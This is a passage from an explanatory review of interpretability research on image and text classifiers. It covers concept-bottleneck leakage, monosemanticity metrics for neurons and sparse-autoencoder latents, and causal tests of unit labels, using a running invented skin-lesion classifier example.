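A second experiment shows how much information can leak when a concept is missing. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the right answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The bottleneck had units for only two. When only one of those two is present, which happens half the time, the third concept determines the answer. A classifier given only the true labels for the two concepts can therefore rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at most 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 99.9% because its units for those two concepts also encoded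 information about the third.

A leaky unit is worse for an auditor than an ordinary wrong label, because the unit's weight partly reflects something other than the named concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the trained model made one of the concepts look more important than it was.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the extra information about the answer y that the probabilities ĉ provide to someone who already knows the yes-or-no concepts c:

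leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is uncertainty in bits. In the experiment with the missing concept, the two true labels left half a bit of uncertainty on average, and the probabilities removed most of it.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that an auditor could run on any bottleneck with labelled concepts. The auditor sorts the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, and trains a simple classifier on only the least relevant ones. If the classifier does better with the model's predicted concepts than with the true labels, the predicted concepts must be leaking. The auditor then adds concepts one at a time and averages the gaps in performance. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) propose two scores, one for leakage about the answer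 and one for leakage between concepts. They report that the scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts.

Preventing leakage is harder. Mahinpei and colleagues tried giving the network a spare unit for the missing concept, but the unit didn't reliably learn it and sometimes picked up the other concepts. Training the units to be uncorrelated didn't work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still share information. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes the ink in the table above, but it doesn't help with the mole whose border the network put at 0.9. A large enough set of yes-or-no units can also still encode a lot about the picture, which they found even with meaningless concepts.

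Removing leakage also shows how well a classifier performs using the named concepts alone. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a bottleneck may lose accuracy if the task depends strongly on unlisted concepts. A side channel around the bottleneck can recover the accuracy, but then part of the decision no longer passes through the named concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that earlier bottlenecks often perform significantly worse than opaque models once researchers control for leakage. The early results, which came from bottlenecks that let probabilities through, therefore probably understate how much accuracy is lost by relying on named concepts.

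### Concepts that a model has already learned

Labelling thousands of pictures with dozens of concepts is expensive, so some researchers have a language model propose the concepts and use CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to judge which pictures contain them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the labels are then only as reliable as CLIP.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, which MIT News described in March 2026, takes another approach. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to extract the concepts that an opaque image classifier has learned. A multimodal language model names the concepts and labels some of the images with them, and the researchers build a bottleneck from the result. These bottlenecks were more accurate than earlier ones that used equally few concepts per decision. According to a summary on daily.dev,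 each explanation uses at most five concepts, the tests included images of skin lesions, and the bottlenecks are still less accurate than opaque models.

This approach makes the search for unknown cues part of building the classifier. If the old classifier relied on ink, "pen marks" may appear on the list of concepts, and the builder can delete it. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) partly automates this step by asking a language model to give low scores to shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. But the language model can reject a shortcut only if it is accurately named. If the autoencoder has merged ink with irregular borders into one concept, that concept will probably get the medical name and stay on the list.

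Useful concepts may also be missing from the list. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied autoencoders for models that handle both images and text. Most of the autoencoders' units were hard to interpret or to use for changing the model's behaviour, and concepts that users wanted were often missing.

### Five features per class

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes the decision simple without naming concepts beforehand. The researchers train an ordinary image network with 2,048 features in its last layer. An optimisation program then picks 50 of these features and assigns five to each class, favouring features that correlate with the class and avoiding near-duplicates. They fix this assignment and train the network further. The score for a class is the sum of its five features, weighted equally.

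QPM is slightly less accurate than the original network. It identified 85.1% of birds correctly, against 86.6% for the original, and 74.2% of photographs in the 1,000-class ImageNet set, against 76.1%. In one trained model, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in one for the head. As expected, the model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler when the Doberman's head was out of view.

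Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that the features are polysemantic. They suggest that a feature has one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset. Their example is a feature that separates the bronzed cowbird, which has a red eye, from the similar shiny cowbird. Within these two species, the feature rises by almost four times its average value when the eye is red. The link between the feature and red eyes weakens as they add less similar birds, because the feature also responds to other things. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns a single feature.

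If the pattern is general, someone who wants to know why the model chose one cowbird over the other can safely read the feature as "red eye". The pattern would help less with a classifier that outputs only "cancer" or "no cancer". Such a classifier has to separate inked moles from lesions with irregular borders, so a feature that mixed the two would be ambiguous for that decision. QPM also gets its general features by having fewer features than classes, which is hardly possible with two classes.

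### A text detector built from latents

Schools, journals and employers use detectors to decide whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built such detectors from the latents of a small language model. Another language model described each latent and used the description to predict the latent's activity on new texts. The researchers kept only latents whose predicted and actual activity correlated at 0.7 or more, and trained a weighted sum of them.

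The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human ones.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | New texts, COLING test set | New texts, RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model retrained as a detector | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Latents of that retrained model | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Latents of the original language model | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
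| Counts of grammar and punctuation | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |

The readable detector in the third row did worse than the opaque one on familiar texts but much better on new ones. The latents may not be the reason, since latents from the retrained model did as badly on new texts as the retrained model itself. The gain seems to come from not retraining the language model. A plain linear probe on the original model might do equally well, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

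Every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained on academic peer reviews was almost perfect, which made them suspect that the task was too easy. They audited the most influential latents and found cues that an accuracy figure would not have revealed. One latent responded to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Others responded to the word "thorough", common in reviews by Llama, and to "see" as a pointer to another passage, common in human reviews. The audit also showed that, on more varied texts, a detector that used an autoencoder without further training relied heavily on signs of document type, such as web-page code and software licences.

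It is a matter of judgement whether these cues are shortcuts. If a model uses double colons everywhere, they are good evidence until a new version of the model stops using them.

The descriptions passed a fairly demanding test, in which a language model rewrote texts to remove one described property at a time. The effect on the detector's score correlated with what its weights implied at about 0.8 on peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 on varied texts. Rewriting AI texts three times using the list of active latents got 60 to 100% of them past the detectors, while a simple request to sound more human never worked on more than 8.7%. So the lists cover much of what the detectors use, but they would also be very useful to anyone trying to evade detection. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were close to perfect and the others were too broad. For example, a latent that fires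 on "Tom" only after "Hello" might be labeled "Tom".

### Single meanings and noisy data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, argue that monosemantic features can make a classifier more accurate when the data are poor. They trained an image network without labels and obtained cleaner features in two ways: with a sparse autoencoder, and with a training method that forbids negative values and leaves most features inactive. Then they trained a simple classifier on each set of features, after changing some of the labels at random. These are the accuracies on 100 classes of photographs:

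| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Autoencoder latents | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The cleaner features performed almost as well as polysemantic ones when the labels were correct, and much better when they were wrong. Their advantage also grew with the amount of noise added to the test images.

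A small mathematical model suggests why. Suppose a network must use one number to represent two features. It can store the first alone, x₁, or a mixture, x₁ − x₂. With correct labels, the mixture separates the classes better because it contains information about both features. Wrong labels weaken the mixture more than the single feature, and when at least a quarter of all labels are wrong, the single feature separates the classes better.

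Zhang and colleagues count a feature as monosemantic if the pictures that activate it mostly belong to one class. A unit that responds to everything the classifier calls "cancer" would score perfectly, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about why the classifier chose that label. Both methods also make features sparser, so the benefit may come from sparsity rather than monosemanticity. The language-model study with 113 datasets, which also tested wrong labels, found no consistent gain from latents.

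Random mistakes are also the easiest kind of labeling error to overcome. With 100 classes and 90% of the labels wrong, the right label is still about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one. But mistakes in medical or hiring data often follow a pattern. If doctors at one hospital regularly overlook melanomas on dark skin, the labels will repeat that error, and a classifier with perfectly monosemantic features could learn it just as well.

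## What counts as one concept, and how it is measured

Researchers use different tests for whether a unit is monosemantic, and a unit can pass one and fail another. One test is whether the images that activate the unit mostly belong to one class, which a unit that fires for everything a classifier calls "cancer" would pass. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of a language model's neuron poles have one main function would be lower if he counted related functions as separate. An auditor who is told that a unit stands for one concept therefore needs to know which test it passed.

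### Five tests and three awkward units

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria for monosemanticity in current research. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, if it reliably detects a particular concept, if a short description covers its behaviour, if it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or if nobody can split it into smaller components.

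Three hypothetical units show how these criteria can conflict. The first fires only for sports cars, but someone has labelled it "car". The second fires for every car, in a network that has to tell sports cars from vans. The third, in a skin classifier, fires when a photograph contains ink or a ruler, which the later layers treat alike.

| Unit | Coherent inputs | Reliable detector | Short description | Single causal role | No useful split |
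|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "car", fires only for sports cars | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fires for every car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fires for ink or a ruler | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the question |

The sports-car unit fails only because its label covers all cars and it misses most of them. The ink-or-ruler unit is harder to judge. It isn't a reliable detector of ink, because rulers also activate it, and its description is short only if "ink or ruler" counts as one. But if doctors mostly draw on the skin or lay down a ruler when a lesion worries them, the unit represents a single concept, "a doctor was already suspicious", which is a very bad reason for a classifier to predict cancer.

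### Two criteria as a definition

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two of these criteria are constitutive, meaning that they make a unit monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic or make it easier for people to understand. Having a short description presumably belongs to the second group.

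By this definition, neuron h3 in the invented skin classifier isn't monosemantic even though it responds only to ink, because it has no effect on the score. That is an odd use of the word, but it would keep an auditor from taking h3 as evidence of how the classifier treats ink.

The definition is less helpful with h1, the neuron that fires for irregular borders and for ink. It sits in the last layer and has one weight, so the classifier can't treat the two cues differently. In the computation, h1 is a single variable, as is every other last-layer neuron in a two-way classifier. Whether it counts as one concept or two then depends entirely on whether splitting it would improve the explanation. A split would greatly help an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier relies on sound medical reasons, but it wouldn't help someone who only wants to calculate the score from h1's value.

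The proposal refers to a chosen level of detail for this reason, so this doesn't refute it. But nobody can certify a unit as monosemantic without saying what the explanation is for. Lewis Smith ran into the same difficulty in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith concedes that the assumption of one meaning per unit is hard to state precisely, and offers a version that depends on what a "good" description of the network would contain.

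Most published measures score how a unit responds to inputs and omit the causal criterion, because testing it requires intervening on the network.

### Scores that need labels

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a unit with labelled regions of pictures. People outline every instance of a concept, the method marks the places where the unit is strongly active, and the score is

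overlap = area in both / area in either

If a unit is strongly active on 300 pixels, ink covers 200, and 150 pixels are in both regions, the overlap is 150 divided by the 350 pixels in either region, or 0.43. The concept with the largest overlap becomes the unit's label.

Suppose h1 marks all 1,000 pixels of irregular border, all 1,000 pixels of ink, and nothing else. Its overlap with each concept is 0.5. If nobody outlined the ink, h1 will get the label "irregular border" with a respectable score, and the auditor won't learn that half of its activity came from ink.

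The class selectivity index needs only the class of each picture:

selectivity = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)

Here m_top is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average across the other classes. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

The index can change a lot when the pictures change, even if the network stays the same. Suppose 80 out of 100 cancers have an irregular border and none has ink, so h1 averages 1.6 for cancers. At the clinic where staff ink 5 out of 100 benign moles, h1 averages 0.1 for benign moles, and its selectivity is 0.88. At the clinic where they ink 60, h1 averages 1.2 for benign moles, and its selectivity is 0.14. Even a selectivity of 0.88 would not show that h1 stands for one concept, because a class such as "cancer" includes many concepts.

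A stricter measure is possible in a toy network, where researchers choose the features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's largest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all of them, and generally counts the neuron as monosemantic if the result is above 0.999. By this measure, h1 would score 0.5. The measure requires a complete list of features, which nobody has for a real classifier.

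### Entropy in chest X-rays

With a partial list of labels, researchers can still measure how widely a unit's activity spreads across them. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a network that had learned to match chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They calculated each unit's correlation r_j with each of 14 labels, turned the correlations into shares, and took the entropy of the shares:

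p_j = |r_j| / Σ |r_j|

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

A unit that correlates with only one label has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that correlates equally with all 14 has an entropy of 3.81 bits. The latents averaged 2.25 bits, and MedCLIP's own neurons averaged 2.38. These averages are equivalent to correlating equally with 4.8 and 5.2 labels, respectively, so the improvement is small. The measure may understate how specific the units are. Fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart often appear together, so even a perfect detector of one would correlate with the other.

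The team then had MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, name each unit from the X-rays that activated it most. MedGemma then used each name to predict which X-rays activated the unit and which didn't, a test where guessing would be right half the time. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 differently named latents and for two of MedCLIP's neurons. Because the autoencoder had 8,192 latents and MedCLIP had 512 neurons, these counts are weak evidence that a typical latent is more monosemantic than a typical neuron.

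Some of the names also combine things that an auditor would want to separate. One latent's name combines a severe collapsed lung with tubes and lines in the chest, and another combines a cardiac device with fluid in the lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so a classifier that relied on the first latent might be detecting the treatment instead of the disease. That latent's name reached 73% accuracy, but this score doesn't show which of the two the latent detects. Renzulli and colleagues write that medical experts still need to check the names.

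### Mixed units with separate levels

Fereidouni and colleagues think a unit can be active for several concepts and still be monosemantic in a useful sense, provided it takes clearly different values for each. They collect the unit's values for each concept and measure the distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 classes, the average distance was 0.405 for a language model's own neurons, 0.621 for the latents of one autoencoder, and 0.680 for those of a larger one.

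They also ran a coarser test, in which they listed the 80 most active units for each concept and counted how many appeared on every list. For four parts of speech, the shared portion was about 38% for neurons and about 18% for latents, so the latents still mixed concepts a good deal.

The separability scores are probably somewhat too favorable to the autoencoders. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 whenever all its activity falls within a single concept. A latent that fires for only one text in the collection therefore scores 1, and autoencoder training rewards rare firing.

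High separability is also not enough for an auditor. If h1 always took the value 2 for an irregular border and 1 for ink, it would separate the two perfectly, but ink would still add 1.5 to a harmless mole's score.

### How alike a unit's pictures are

Without labels, an auditor can check whether the pictures that excite a unit resemble one another. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, turned this check into a score. A separate network, the image encoder, converts every picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity s of two pictures is the cosine between their lists. The researchers rescale the unit's activations a so that the lowest in the test set is 0 and the highest is 1. They then average the similarity over all pairs of pictures, giving more weight to pairs that both excite the unit:

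score = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

Suppose three pictures activate a unit at 1, 1 and 0.5 after rescaling, and no other picture activates it at all.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Pictures 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pictures 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 2 | | 1.00 |

The score is 1/2, or 0.5, using the formula as *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives it, which divides by the total weight. The formula printed in the original paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which would make the score 0.33 for these three pictures. Anyone comparing scores from different papers should therefore check which formula each one uses.

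A unit's score depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. If a different encoder gave picture 3 a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, the same unit would score 0.8. Pach and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Such a network may rate two close-ups of moles as almost identical even if only one has ink beside it. If it gave every pair of mole pictures a similarity of 0.9, every unit in a skin classifier, including h1, would score 0.9.

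CLIP's best neuron scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. The rescaling probably accounts for part of this gap. CLIP's neurons take both negative and positive values, so their value for an ordinary picture is near the middle of the rescaled range, while a latent is exactly 0 for most pictures.

Suppose a neuron activates at 1 for ten pictures of koalas and at 0.5 for 990 assorted pictures, while a latent activates at 1 for the same koalas and at 0 for everything else. Both would pick out the koalas perfectly, but the neuron's score would be close to the average similarity of random pictures, because pairs of koalas carry less than 0.04% of the total weight. The latent's score would be the average similarity between the koala pictures.

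### Training for the score

Comparing every pair of pictures takes a long time when there are many of them. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a shortcut that gives exactly the same result. If e_n is the encoder's list for picture n, scaled to length 1, then

Σ a_n a_m s_nm = ½(‖Σ a_n e_n‖² − Σ a_n²)

where the sum on the left runs over pairs and those on the right over single pictures. The computer needs to go through the pictures only once. For 65,536 pictures, this cut the time from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

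With the shortcut, computing the score took little enough compute to use it during training, so the team rewarded autoencoders for raising it. Their best example is a latent that looked like a polar-bear detector when strongly active but responded to sports and food when weakly active. It still ranked 426th for monosemanticity. After training with the reward, the latent at the same index responded mostly to polar bears and other bears at every activation strength.

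Once training rewards a score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that a unit represents one concept. Class purity, the share of a latent's pictures that belong to its most common class, is better evidence because training didn't target it. It rose for every combination of encoder and autoencoder, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723.

### Asking people

Pach and colleagues tested their score against the judgments of 71 people, who answered 1,000 questions in total. Each question showed the pictures that most strongly activated each of two units, and people chose the set that was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The score is therefore good enough to tell a clean unit from a very mixed one, at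 least when people judge them by the pictures that activate them most.

*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) reports an earlier experiment on whether people could predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw pictures that excited a unit strongly and others that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would excite it more. None of the nine networks tested was easier to interpret this way than InceptionV1, the 2014 network with the supposed cat-and-car neuron.

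Zimmermann's result seems to conflict with Cammarata's report that people can interpret almost every last-layer neuron in modern designs. Both may be right, because Zimmermann's participants saw only a few pictures per unit, while Cammarata's team could study a neuron for as long as it liked. A busy auditor's situation might be closer to that of the participants.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted another kind of prediction test from language models to images. They cut each picture into patches and used a captioning model to describe every patch. They then gave a language model the captions from five pictures that strongly activated a latent, along with the latent's value on each patch, and had it propose what the latent responds to. A language model then used this proposal to predict the latent's values on five other strongly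 activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

The researchers checked this score in a user study and compared it with standard measures, including Pach and colleagues' similarity score. The standard measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. Two scores that people endorse can disagree because the people answered different questions. Pictures can look alike even when no one can say which part of them the unit responds to.

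The captions are a weak point for audits. If the captioning model describes a patch as "skin" and leaves out a faint pen mark, the language model cannot identify ink as what the latent responds to.

### Five descriptions for one unit

Most automated tools write one description per unit, which hides any mix of concepts the unit responds to. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sort them into five groups with K-means, and have a language model describe each group. If the five descriptions are similar, they count the unit as monosemantic. One neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL had earlier been labelled "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

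One way to test a description of a unit is to generate texts that fit it and measure how often the unit responds more strongly to one of these than to a random text. A useless description would score 0.5.

| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Gemma Scope autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Average of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Best method with one description per unit | 0.64 | 0.62 |

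The best of five descriptions has an unfair advantage over a single description. An earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* measured this advantage by giving GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65. PRISM's best-of-five score on these neurons should therefore be compared with 0.65 instead of 0.5, which reduces its gain from 0.35 to 0.20. PRISM's average description is about as good as the older method's single description.

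A tool can describe a unit consistently and still be wrong. PRISM rated the latents the most monosemantic of the units tested because their five descriptions resembled one another the most. But even the best descriptions predicted the latents' behaviour only slightly better than chance. In the human check of PRISM's ratings, one co-author judged only six units.

### Latents that split, and latents with holes

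Autoencoders can produce very clean latents that are still misleading. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. A latent for ink might become three, for ink to the left of the lesion, to its right and above it. Each would have coherent pictures and a short description, so the dictionary's average score might well go up.

The auditor's job gets harder, though, because the auditor has to notice that the three latents belong together. Suppose ink causes 60 false alarms, spread evenly across the three. Ablating one latent clears only 20, and each ranks lower in a list of influences than a single ink latent would.

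Feature absorption makes a latent fail to activate on some inputs that contain its concept. Suppose a layer represents ink by the direction (1, 0) and purple by (0, 1), and that the only purple thing in the photographs is ink. A photograph with black ink gives (1, 0), and one with purple ink gives (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for ink and one for purple can reconstruct (1, 1) by setting both latents to 1, for a total activation of 2.

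Now suppose the purple latent points along the diagonal, halfway between the two directions. If every direction in the dictionary has length 1, this latent can rebuild (1, 1) on its own, with a value of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but autoencoder training penalises the sum of the latent values, so the reconstruction with a sum of 1.41 has a lower penalty than the one with a sum of 2. The ink latent then stops firing for purple ink.

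Every photograph that activates this ink latent contains ink, so the latent would score well on any measure based on what activates a unit. If an auditor ablates it, the classifier will stop flagging moles with black ink but still flag those with purple ink, and the auditor may conclude that something other than ink is responsible. To discover that the latent misses some ink, the auditor has to start from photographs labelled as containing ink and count how many fail to activate it.

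### Good scores from networks that learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so a measure of learned concepts should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described the autoencoders' latents, and the researchers then tested whether the descriptions could be used to recognise the words that activated each latent.

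In many settings, the latents of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The descriptions of the random networks' latents were accurate, because these latents mostly responded to one word or a few. A random network can pass on such patterns from the text without having learned anything. In later layers, the trained networks' latents responded to a wider range of words, but the usual scores barely reflected this.

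An untrained skin classifier might similarly have latents for redness or dark edges because photographs contain red areas and dark edges. The labels for these latents would be accurate, but they wouldn't be evidence of what the network had learned from training. This supports the view that a monosemantic unit must both respond to coherent inputs and play a role in the network's computation.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, included a random network in a study of 909,873 CT and MRI images. They scored a latent by the ten images that activated it most:

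score = coherence × specificity

Coherence is the average overlap between the lists of organs visible in pairs of these images. Specificity is 1 − H/log 121, where H is the entropy of the organs that appear and 121 is the number of organ labels. If all ten images show the same single organ, the latent scores 1 on both measures. If they all show the same five organs, coherence is still 1 but specificity falls to 0.66, so a latent for a broad concept such as "upper abdomen" scores lower.

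They tried 32 autoencoder settings for each network and averaged the ten best latents from each setting:

| Network | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 (trained on general images) | 0.356 to 0.714 |
| BiomedParse (trained on biomedical images) | 0.036 to 0.394 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.038 to 0.202 |

The general-purpose network did best, even though the images were medical. The paper describes the random network's scores as well below those of both trained networks, but their range overlaps with that of the trained BiomedParse. A score of 0.15 from BiomedParse would therefore not be evidence that training produced the latent. The autoencoders also reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variation in the random network's activations, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence of learning either.

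In a second test, a medical model tried to choose the right description of a latent from five candidates. It succeeded for 83 of DINOv3's 100 best latents and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance. These results are weaker than they look because the four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen latents, so telling a head from an abdomen would often have been enough. No doctors rated the latents, and the images showed only normal anatomy, so the study doesn't show whether latents for signs of disease would be as clean.

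### When a few latents do most of the work

An average over a whole dictionary gives every latent the same weight, but some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

dominance = |h_i| / Σ |h_j|

In the language-model autoencoders examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for over 30% in some autoencoders.

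Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, of which 990 respond to a single concept and score 1, while 10 respond to a mix of concepts and score 0. The average score is 0.99. If the 10 mixed latents carry 30% of the activation, weighting by dominance lowers the score to 0.70. For this reason, Zhang and Wang's test, DAME, examines latents by dominance. They found that the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate one another.

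They also explain how a rare latent can mix concepts without being detected. In their example, a latent fires only for Socrates and for Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. If a researcher tests its description on 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that none activates the latent. Almost any description of something rare would then appear correct.

As Zhang and Wang acknowledge, a very active latent doesn't necessarily have much effect on the output. An auditor can better account for this by weighting each latent by its contribution to the classifier's score. This matters because mixed latents could determine most of the borderline cases even if they make up only 1% of the dictionary.

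### Giving neurons a unit of measurement

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) proposes a way to make readings of single neurons repeatable. Wilam argues that studies disagree largely because researchers choose their own test inputs and thresholds without stating them. The method therefore begins with a written list of everything that may vary in the inputs, and how often.

The researcher generates three sets of inputs from this list. In a version for skin photographs, set A might contain ink drawn around lesions and set B the same ink somewhere irrelevant, such as on a label, with everything else matched. Set C would contain ordinary photographs. A neuron's reading is then

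reading = (average over A − average over B) / ordinary spread

where the spread comes from set C. If a neuron averages 2.0 on set A and 0.2 on set B, and its ordinary spread is 0.6, the reading is 3. A reading of 3 means the same thing for a neuron whose values usually vary by tenths as for one whose values vary by tens.

The researcher then generates the inputs a second time. The difference between the two sets of readings, called the noise unit, shows how much the results change by chance. Nine checks follow. Two are pass-or-fail tests for whether readings appear even when there is nothing to find, for example after shuffling the labels of sets A and B. The other seven give the limits within which the readings hold. An untrained network provides a further baseline.

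Wilam tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes code, using 188 elements of the Python language as concepts. The two sets of readings agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986, compared with about 0.71 in untrained networks. But changing the mix of inputs moved the readings by a median of 2.34 noise units, and the readings for only 4 of the 188 elements moved by less than one unit. A hospital that relied on readings from another hospital with different cameras and patients would have to expect similar shifts.

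The model also divided the concepts differently from how a programmer might. In Python, the word "for" can start a loop or form part of a more compact expression. Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the highest readings for each use and found that the two groups shared only about a quarter of their neurons, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Even among ordinary loops, those at the start of a line and indented ones shared only about half. Anyone looking for a single set of "for" neurons would have mixed several groups together.

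Nobody has yet tried the method on a classifier, and it can measure only concepts that somebody has named. A high reading for one concept also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. In the skin classifier, h1 would have high readings for both ink and irregular borders, and an auditor would have to think of measuring both to discover that it was polysemantic.

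## Whether a unit's label matches what the classifier uses

If an auditor labels a unit "ink" and reports that the classifier relies on ink, the report depends on three claims: that the unit fires for ink, that the unit affects the decision, and that ink affects the decision through the unit. Any of these can be true while another is false.

### A separate test for each claim

The auditor checks whether the unit fires for ink by looking at photographs that activate it and at photographs of ink that don't. The auditor then ablates the unit to see whether it affects the decision. Testing whether ink affects the decision through the unit requires two photographs of the same mole, one with ink and one after someone has washed it off. The auditor runs the classifier on the inked photograph but holds the unit at the value it had on the clean one. If the ink now changes the score less than it does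 when the unit is free to vary, the difference is the part of the ink's effect that normally goes through the unit.

The invented skin classifier with three neurons shows how the tests can disagree:

score = 1.5·h1 + 1.0·h2 + 0·h3 − 2

Ink on a benign mole raises h1 and h3 from 0 to 2, and the score from −2 to +1. If the auditor holds h1 at 0, the inked photograph scores −2 again, so the whole effect of ink on the score goes through h1. If the auditor holds h3 at 0 instead, the score stays at +1.

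Now suppose that staff at one clinic lay a ruler beside every lesion with uneven colour. Unit h2 responds to the colour, but the photographs that most activate it all contain rulers, so the auditor labels it "ruler". One of these photographs sets h2 to 3 and scores +1. Ablating h2 lowers the score to −2, which the auditor could mistake for confirmation that the classifier relies on rulers. Removing the ruler from the photograph leaves h2 at 3 and the score at +1.

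| Unit and label | Do the activating photographs fit the label? | Change in score when the unit is zero | Change in score when the cue is gone | Part of that change that goes through the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, "ink" | Only some of them | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| h3, "ink" | Yes | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| h2, "ruler" | Yes, at this clinic | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron with the worst label is the only one through which its cue affects the decision.

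Washing ink off a mole before photographing it again may also redden the skin, and the auditor might mistake the effect of the redness for the effect of the ink. For a unit in an earlier layer, the effect that passes through the unit and the effect that bypasses it may not add up to the total effect, because later ReLUs can cut off either one.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

The best-known ablation experiment seemed to show that neurons with clear meanings are unimportant. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) calculated the class selectivity index for neurons in three image classifiers, set the neurons to zero one at a time, and measured how much worse each network did. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage (rank correlation 0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs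 into ten classes, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. They suggested that highly selective neurons might harm a network, and that explanations based on them could mislead.

They also noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features. A neuron that detects irregular borders could matter a great deal even if it responds to several classes.

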